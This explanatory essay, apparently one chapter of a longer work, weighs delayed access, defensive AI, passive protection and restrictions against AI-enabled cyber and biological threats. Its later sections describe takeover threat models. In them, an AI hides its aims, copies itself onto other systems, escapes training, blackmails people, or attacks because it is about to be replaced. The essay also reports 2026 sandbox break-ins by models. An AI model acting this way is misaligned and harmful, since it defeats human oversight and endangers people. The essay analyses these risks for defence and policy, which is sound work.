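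Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports her because it suggests that others could find them too. Her objection is weaker when the worry is theft, since a pause would leave less for a thief to take. The announcements may also have helped rivals, who learned from them that there was something to find. In Bostrom's thought experiment, the unemployed physicists got the same kind of hint from the ban on nuclear physics.

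A pause also protects more systems when their owners carry out the replacement faster. A six-month pause would protect an extra 6% of systems before attackers caught up if owners spread the replacement evenly over the nine years to the end of 2035, and an extra 17% if they spread it over three years. Both figures assume that a pause delays attackers by its full length, which Goldwasser doubts.

Even a finished replacement may come too late to protect secrets. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they have the means. The mathematician Michele Mosca's rule is that the time a secret must last plus the time needed to replace the cryptography must be shorter than the time until someone can break the existing cryptography. If a file must stay secret for ten years and its owner needs six months to switch, the old cryptography has to hold for more than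 ten and a half years.

Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, draws attention to "crypto-agility", which means designing a system so that engineers can replace one algorithm with another without rebuilding the rest. This would also help defenders respond to weaknesses discovered later, because they could install a replacement algorithm faster, provided that a sound one exists.

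### Leaks, unequal protection and concentrated power

A theft or leak can end the delay at any time. Bernardi and colleagues note that Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after the company began giving it to researchers on request. Sharing a model with more defenders also makes a leak more likely. If each partner organisation had an independent 0.1% chance of a leak each month, the chance of at least one leak in six months would be 26% with 50 partners and 70% with 200. Leaked access to a hosted model does less damage than stolen weights, because the company can cut off that access.

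Keeping the group small leaves most organisations without direct help. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools, about a thousand times as many as had joined Glasswing by June. When a partner writes software that others use, one fix can protect all its customers, but exclusion matters more for a hospital with its own unusual systems, which no partner may ever examine.

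Someone also has to decide who counts as a defender. A company that decides this gains power over its competitors and customers, and a government could use the same control for its own spying or hacking. The article that interstice posted reports that the NSA had privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models. If officials make such decisions in secret, outsiders cannot check whether the danger was real or whether the restriction lasted longer than necessary.

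### Time that nobody uses

Delaying access helps only if defenders use the time to prepare. In 2025 Toner judged that the buffer for AI models able to help novices make known pathogens had already begun. She listed stricter DNA-synthesis screening as one possible response, but more than a year later the United States still had no general legal requirement to screen.

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan say that governments neglect resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand and adapt to harm, because it requires laws, money and cooperation between many agencies. Restricting a few AI companies takes only a decision by the executive, so Kapoor and Narayanan fear that governments will choose this easier measure even though it protects less.

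Kapoor and Narayanan call a government measure more "extraordinary" the more it rests on predicted harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal democratic procedures. They accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time. But enforcing a lasting ban would require controlling both open-weight models and ordinary access to capable hosted models. They also expect each new technology to bring demands for similar powers.

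They point out that the US government once restricted the export of encryption software and proposed requiring a backdoor for officials. Courts and later governments reversed these policies, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. They also note that programs far better than people at finding software flaws have been free to download for years, and that defenders now rely on them.

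Those examples involve harms that society could survive and learn from, as it did with the early internet worms. Society would have a much worse chance to learn from a first attack that killed millions of people. The essay is most persuasive about hacking, where most attacks are small and frequent. It also makes a good case for controlling biological materials, which Kapoor and Narayanan favour. Such controls work whether or not an attacker uses AI.

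### When no defence is in sight

If nobody knows how to build a defence, as may be true for mirror bacteria, no realistic delay would give defenders enough time. A six-month delay would then only postpone the danger by six months. This is the best argument for the lasting restrictions that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want. If wide availability of some capability brought a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, keeping it scarce for 20 years would avoid about an 18% chance of catastrophe.

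This argument is stronger because open release cannot be undone, while a developer can still release a model that it held back unnecessarily. Toner concedes that adaptation may fail if AI advances very fast, if several threats arrive together, or if a new technique suddenly makes models people have already downloaded much more dangerous. She supports limited delays for these reasons, but still expects attempts to control a fixed level of capability indefinitely to fail as costs fall.

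Governments can partly avoid this problem by restricting something whose cost falls more slowly than AI's. Making mirror life still requires specialised laboratories and large research budgets, so a ban on that work could last much longer than a ban on every AI model with the relevant knowledge. It would also leave other uses of the models unrestricted. The ban would have to cover every country with capable laboratories, but even rival governments have a reason to agree when they are all in danger.

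A lasting restriction would be especially hard to enforce in cryptography, because an attacker would need only the mathematical method and enough computing power. Pimpale (2026) warns in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that public-key encryption rests on uncertain mathematical assumptions and that AI might break it. If the post-quantum standards failed along with the older ones, people might have to exchange secret keys in advance, in person or by courier, which would be impractical for most of the internet.

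## Using defensive AI to stop a hostile AI or its user

Defenders who get early access to a powerful AI model could use it to fight other AI systems. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was Meta's chief AI scientist before he founded AMI Labs, expects this to work. In March 2024 he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*) that if one AI system goes rogue, people can use well-behaved ones against it, setting "my smart AI police against your rogue AI". In the same interview, he accepted that some people will do bad things, but said they will not have better technology than good people, so it will be "my good AI against your bad AI".

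Defenders start with large advantages. Governments and big companies have far more money and computing power than any terrorist group. They can hire staff openly, inspect their own networks, and call on the police and allies, while an attacker who recruits helpers risks exposure. Developers can also give defenders a new model months before attackers get anything comparable, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing.

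LeCun adds that AI improves gradually, and he does not think anyone will discover the secret of human-level AI and switch it on one day. He expects many groups to make progress in small steps and each advance to spread quickly. His example is AlphaGo, a Go-playing program that others reproduced within three months. If nobody gets far ahead, no single AI system can overwhelm all the rest.

He compares the defence to a spam filter. If a foreign government used AI to mislead voters, its messages would have to get past each voter's own AI assistant, which would be at least as capable and would discard them unread. The example suits his argument well because the assistant stands between the attacker and the target, whereas a pathogen can reach people without passing through one. The assistant also acts at once with its owner's permission, and a missed message does little damage.

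LeCun held the same view in October 2026 and was not worried (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). In Seoul he repeated that no AI could suddenly appear and dominate humanity, because progress is gradual (Park, 2026, for the Korean news site iNews24). He blames that year's break-ins by AI models on leaky sandboxes, the isolated environments in which developers test them (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). Anthropic partly agrees, since it attributed its own incidents to both poor operational security and the models' reasoning. But the incidents were not a success for AI police either, because Anthropic found its cases by searching old records, in one case seven months after the event.

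Gradual progress can also be too fast for many defenders. AI models took eight months to go from first beating AISI's weakly defended test network to reliably beating a hardened one. The improvement was spread over several models, but few hospitals or power companies can rebuild their defences in that time.

AISafety.info's *Why can't we just use a friendly AI to stop bad AIs?* sets two conditions for a plan like LeCun's. The defensive AI must be reliably good, which nobody yet knows how to ensure, and it must keep a strong advantage over any hostile AI. LeCun's own remarks in 2024 show that the first condition is hard to meet. He agreed that large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, are not controllable. His good AI would have a different design, with rules such as obeying humans built into its goals, and he expected building it to take at least a decade.

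### Why a good AI might still fail

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that a powerful AI could meet the first condition and still fail to protect the world. He writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of human mental work. He argues that destruction can be easier than protection, that people may not trust a good AGI enough to let it act, and that defenders have limited resources and obey laws and norms. Defenders must also prevent some harms before they begin, including the creation of a dangerous AGI.

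Defence can be much harder than attack. As a crude example, O'Keefe points out that if an AI system poisoned the atmosphere, people would have to spend enormous sums on sealed environments to survive, while the AI system would need no such protection.

Defenders can have far more computing power than a hostile AI and still have only a small advantage, because they use most of it for other work, such as answering customers' questions and writing software. Suppose law-abiding organisations have 99% of the world's computing power for AI and a hostile system has 1%. If the organisations use 2% of their share for defence and the hostile system uses all of its share to attack, the defenders' advantage is about 2:1 instead of 99:1. They would lose any contest in which protection takes more than twice as much computing power as attack. They could move more computing power to defence in an emergency,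 but they would first have to notice the attack and agree to move it.

Checking every action before a defensive AI takes it slows its response, but an owner who skips the checks risks mistakes that spread as fast as the faulty CrowdStrike update. A hostile AI can act without approval and doesn't have to keep anything running. In the 2025 hacking trials, having to keep systems running was enough on its own to cut the defending agents' success rate by more than half.

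Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, international coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. The options he thinks might work are extreme. Governments could forcibly prevent anyone from building AGI, people could rely on friendly AGIs that humans cannot correct or switch off, or survivors could build a huge defence system after a first catastrophe. He considers all of them unlikely to happen. An AI that humans cannot correct would avoid the delay of asking permission, but nobody could stop it if it misjudged a threat.

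He explains convincingly why good intentions and a large share of computing power are not enough, but his argument is less persuasive as a reason to give up on ordinary defences, which may still stop weaker attackers and gain time against stronger ones.

### Defenders who must obey the law

*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, a forum post from July 2025, examines the legal problem in more detail. It is about "takeover-level" AI, meaning AI that could seize power from humanity, and describes two ways such an AI might attack.

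In the slow version, companies and governments come to depend on an AI that hides its real aims. It gains control of factories and other resources, then strikes once it is strong enough to win. In the fast version, which the post calls a "blitz", a less capable AI attacks during or soon after its development, perhaps by hacking infrastructure or blackmailing people. It might gamble on a small chance of success because its developers are about to replace it. It might also want something short of world control, or overestimate its chances.

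A defensive AI that obeys its operators also has to obey the law, because the operators would be liable for what it did. But a hostile AI can spread to any server it can hack and pay people with stolen money. In a blitz, the hostile AI breaks laws at once, which gives defenders the authority to act but little time. In the slow scenario, defenders may have years, but no clear legal ground to intervene until late.

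What a defensive AI may do depends on who runs it. The post compares five possible legal forms:

| Legal form | What the AI could do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Security company | Defend its clients' systems | Few powers over anyone else's systems |
| Police | Use wider powers against lawbreakers | Only on the state's own territory, and only once someone has broken a law |
| Army | Act against foreign enemies | Bound by the law of war, and normally barred from acting against citizens |
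| Security service | Carry out secret operations at home or abroad | Discovery could lead to a wider conflict |
| Sovereign | Anything the constitution allows | It would be running the state, or closely advising whoever does |

Police in many countries can act before an attack, because preparing a terrorist attack or developing a biological weapon is itself a crime. But they would have no grounds to stop an AI that gained power by persuading people and never broke a law.

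Governments could give defensive AI systems more freedom, but the post warns that looser rules could threaten citizens. Illegal action could also provoke a public backlash, and a more powerful AI would provoke a greater one. In an extreme case, the AI might have to seize power to keep operating outside the law. The post therefore treats legal limits as fairly fixed. It also lists advantages of staying within the law, including money, staff, public trust and help from the authorities.

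### A suspicious building abroad

A hypothetical case shows where the law slows defenders down. A company in country A runs a defensive AI that checks orders for laboratory suppliers. The AI detects a worrying pattern of deliveries to a private building in country B and estimates a 10% chance that someone there is preparing a biological attack.

The AI is allowed to read the suppliers' records, because the suppliers are the company's clients, but it is not allowed to look inside the building. Breaking into the occupants' computers might settle the question within minutes, but it would probably be a crime in country B, and any evidence it found might be useless in court.

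Whether 10% is enough to act on depends on the action. Let $p$ be the probability that the threat is real, $H$ the harm that acting would prevent if it is, and $C$ the harm of acting by mistake. Acting is better on average if

$$p > \frac{C}{C+H}$$

If the attack would do 10,000 times as much harm as a mistaken police search, a search is worthwhile at any probability above about 0.01%. But if police searched every building that just reached that probability, they would search about 10,000 innocent ones for each real plot. Courts usually want much stronger evidence, and the 10% estimate might or might not satisfy them. If a mistaken missile strike could start a war as harmful as the attack, the threshold for a strike is 50%, so a 10% probability would make a search worthwhile but not a strike.

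The company cannot order either, so it has to pass on its warning. The times below are invented:

| Step | Who does it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the pattern | Defensive AI | 10 minutes |
| Check and report it | Company staff | 1 day |
| Assess the report and contact country B | Country A's police | 3 days |
| Get permission for a search | Country B's police and a judge | 4 days |
| Search the building | Country B's police | 1 day |

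The response takes just over nine days. An AI that worked a hundred times faster would save less than ten minutes. The police arrive in plenty of time if the occupants need another month, but two days late if they need only a week. The two governments could save far more time by agreeing beforehand how to handle such warnings. If this cut the two middle steps to a day each, the search would finish after about four days.

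The response could fail completely if country B's government refused to help or was protecting the occupants. Country A would then have to choose between diplomatic pressure and an operation by its army or security service, and a 10% probability may be far too low to justify the operation.

The company's one quick option is to ask its clients to hold back further deliveries. This requires no foreign court order and may be enough if the occupants still need supplies. Defensive AI makes this kind of upstream control more useful by detecting the pattern early.

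A rogue AI on rented servers could be easier to stop than people in a building, because the owner might agree to shut it down at once. The post also describes two cases in which the owner refuses, either because they want the AI to take over or because they see no danger. The defenders would then still have to persuade the police.

### When losing one domain loses everything

Most plans for defensive AI combine several imperfect layers, an approach called the Swiss cheese model because each layer has holes that the others cover. The post illustrates it with a fictional logistics AI, LogiCore-7, which passes its safety tests and then secretly copies itself onto other systems. Security software detects unusual traffic, separate monitors detect unusual use of computing power, and human operators isolate the AI before it can do more. The story shows how the layers are meant to work, but because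 it is fictional, it is not evidence that real defenders would react in time.

Under what the post calls the "single domain theorem", the whole defence fails if the attacker can win in one domain, such as hacking or biology, and winning there is enough for takeover.

The theorem only restates its premise, because calling victory in a domain sufficient for takeover already means that a takeover follows from it. It does not identify any such domain or give the chance that an attacker would win there. It is a special case of a condition in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, under which an attack achieves something if it succeeds at even one point.

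It is still a useful reminder about how to combine probabilities. If $n$ domains are each sufficient for takeover, and defenders hold domain $i$ with an independent probability $q_i$, then

$$P(\text{defence holds}) = q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_n$$

If defenders have a 95% chance of holding each of five domains, they hold all five 77% of the time. If they have a 99% chance in four domains and 60% in the fifth, they hold all five 58% of the time. Perfecting the four strong domains would raise that only to 60%, while improving the weak one to 80% would raise it to 77%. Defenders should therefore spend most on the weakest domain in which a successful attack would be enough to cause mass harm, unless that domain is much harder to improve.

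Layers are still useful. An attacker needs to win in only one sufficient domain, but must get past every layer in that domain. Three independent layers that each stop 80% of attacks would together let through 0.8%. Each sufficient domain therefore needs its own layers, or layers that cover several domains, such as monitoring of the AI itself.

There may be few domains that a hostile AI could use on their own to cause mass harm. In the post's example, an AI escapes from its training environment, persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon and threatens to do so again. That takes hacking, persuasion and control of a weapon, so defenders can stop the AI at several points. If they had an even chance of stopping it at each of the four steps, it would succeed about 6% of the time.

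Biology is a better candidate. The post rates it as strongly favouring offence and suggests that an extremely deadly biological weapon might be enough for a takeover. But an AI that killed most people while it still depended on them would soon lose power and maintenance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) account for this in *Superintelligence Strategy* by imagining an AI that hacks humanoid robots, uses them to release biological weapons and later rebuilds industry under its own control. That plan needs robots that can replace human workers, and they acknowledge that humanoid robots were still rudimentary.

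The theorem is more worrying when the attacker belongs to Bostrom's apocalyptic residual than when it is an AI that wants to rule. Someone who only wants to destroy could do so with one sufficiently deadly weapon, and would not need robots or a plan for afterwards.

### Protecting people instead of hunting attackers

Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, promotes "defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that protect people. His *My response to AI 2027* (2025) replies to a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In its pessimistic ending, an AI kills almost everyone in 2030 with biological weapons that spread unnoticed. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly as they are. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with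 factories by 2030, the second strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters.

He estimates that cleaner air might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four, instant testing by three and stronger immunity by 1.5. Together, these would cut it by a factor of 18. The $R$ of measles would fall from about 15 to 0.83, and the disease would die out.

These figures assume that people use the measures almost everywhere. If the measures cut spread by a factor of 18 where they were used and had no effect elsewhere, stopping measles would require using them in the places where nearly 99% of transmission normally happens. For a disease with an $R$ of 3, 71% would be enough, which is much more achievable but still far beyond what any country has installed.

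Buterin expects a full biological attack by an AI to be extremely dangerous, but thinks a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already holds a powerful position. This argument is reasonable for an AI in the slow scenario, which has a lot to lose. It is much weaker for an AI that expects its developers to replace it next month, and it doesn't apply to a person who is willing to die.

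Buterin acknowledges that he is more optimistic about computer security than most experts. He expects that once strong tools for finding flaws are widely available, developers will find all the important flaws before they release a program. A few months earlier, Hendrycks and colleagues had pointed out that critical infrastructure often goes unpatched for long periods, sometimes years or decades, because it cannot stop running or its software maker has gone out of business. They accept that frequently updated programs such as the Chrome browser are more resilient. So new software may become secure, as Buterin expects, long before old equipment does, and an attacker can target the old equipment.

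His plan depends on three conditions:

- Local authorities that the hostile AI does not control must run physical security.
- The AI must be unable to hack all the defences at once.
- It must not control information so completely that nobody wants to prepare.

Buterin wants people to have AI assistants that run on their own devices and are loyal to them, so that a person facing a very persuasive AI would have a slightly less capable one to analyse its arguments. This resembles LeCun's spam filter. Buterin thinks it would be enough at first to protect the politicians, officials and programmers who make the main decisions.

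All three conditions are much easier to meet against one person with an AI model than against an AI that already runs much of the economy. Buterin's defences therefore look more promising against a single human attacker, even though the prospect of failure may not deter that person.

He prefers defences that "armor the sheep" to those that "hunt down all the wolves". The second kind includes mass surveillance, which he thinks a powerful AI could take over and use for its own attack. Passive protection also avoids most of the legal delay in the example of the building abroad. Country A can filter the air in its own schools and offices without a foreign warrant or proof that anyone is planning an attack, but it has to start years earlier.

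### When a defence makes an attack more attractive

A 2026 essay from the blog The Course Correct warns against "naive defensive acceleration", the belief that safety depends mainly on inventing defensive technology faster. Like Garfinkel and Dafoe, the essay holds that a technology has no fixed balance between offence and defence. It adds that a defence that helps in one conflict can make another more dangerous.

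Its example uses three imaginary countries and ratios of the attacker's cost to the defender's, as in Lynn-Jones's definition. The ratio is 3:1 when Countryland attacks Nationplace, which favours defence, and 1:6 when Nationplace attacks Countryland, which favours offence. Their product is 1:2, and since this is below 1, both countries have a reason to attack first. Countryland then builds walls that raise the second ratio to 1:1. The product rises to 3:1, and both countries now do better by defending.

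But a third country, Stateground, secretly has contagious biological weapons. It never used them because the disease would have spread back across the border, and Countryland's walls now remove that risk. The essay gives this conflict an invented ratio of 1:50. The geometric mean of 3 and 1/50 is about 1:4, so the three countries together are worse off than the ratio of 3 alone implies. The essay leaves open how to combine such ratios, and weighting each conflict by the deaths it could cause might make the result worse.

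Real border walls would seldom stop a disease, but the mechanism is plausible. If one country secretly vaccinated its population against a pathogen, it could release the pathogen without fearing that the disease would spread back to its own people. Shared defences carry less of this risk, because the pathogen would be useless as a weapon if every country had the vaccine. Governments can therefore reduce the danger by publishing a defence and helping others to adopt it.

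Rivals may also mistake a defensive AI for a weapon. An AI that can break into a hostile data centre to shut down a rogue system can also break into any other. Rivals could respond by building their own or by attacking first, much as missile defences encourage them to build more missiles. Rivals have less reason to fear an AI that only checks a country's own networks.

When the threat is a lone bioterrorist, the essay's warning is mostly about side effects on other conflicts. According to the essay, careful work on defence is still valuable, as are alliances and institutions that can investigate and stop threats.

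### Who should have the technology

Hendrycks and colleagues instead conclude from the difficulty of defence that governments must deny dangerous AI capabilities to rogue actors. They propose a rule for technologies that can both help and harm. If a technology favours defence, developers should spread it widely. If it favours offence and could cause a catastrophe, governments should limit its spread. If it favours offence but the harm would stay local, whether to limit its spread is debatable.

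They place AI for biology and for attacks on critical infrastructure in the second group. Cures take longer to develop than new pathogens, and a pathogen multiplies while people work on a cure. They also argue that one person could cause a permanent loss of control by releasing a single capable AI without safeguards. LeCun would reply that other AI systems could stop it. The models that broke into real organisations in 2026 did not cause such severe harm, but that is weak evidence of what far more capable models would do.

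The rule is hard to apply to a whole AI model, which may help defenders with software and attackers with biology. The Course Correct makes the same objection to the idea of a single offence-defence balance. Developers can partly solve the problem by applying the rule to each capability separately, for example by filtering dangerous biology from a model's training data before releasing it for general use. Toner's objection also remains, because a permanent restriction becomes harder to enforce as the cost of matching any given capability falls.

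Buterin argues that defence becomes unrealistic when one actor gets far ahead of everyone else, so AI has to spread widely enough to maintain a balance of power. If a single leading AI turned out to be hostile, nobody else would have the means to resist it. He does not want to speed up the most advanced AI, and would support a treaty regulating the most advanced hardware.

The two positions are partly compatible. A balance of power requires several governments and companies to have strong AI, but it doesn't require the public to have a model that can help make a biological weapon. Twenty well-guarded organisations could check one another without making such a model available to the few people who would use it to cause mass death. But each additional organisation is another place from which the model could leak, and all of them would have to protect it well.

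A small group of defenders could also become a danger. AISafety.info notes that a group of coordinated defensive AIs might end up with uncontested power, which it links to Hendrycks's term "AI Leviathan". They could then prevent a hostile AI from causing ruin, but people outside the group could not resist if the defenders abused their position.
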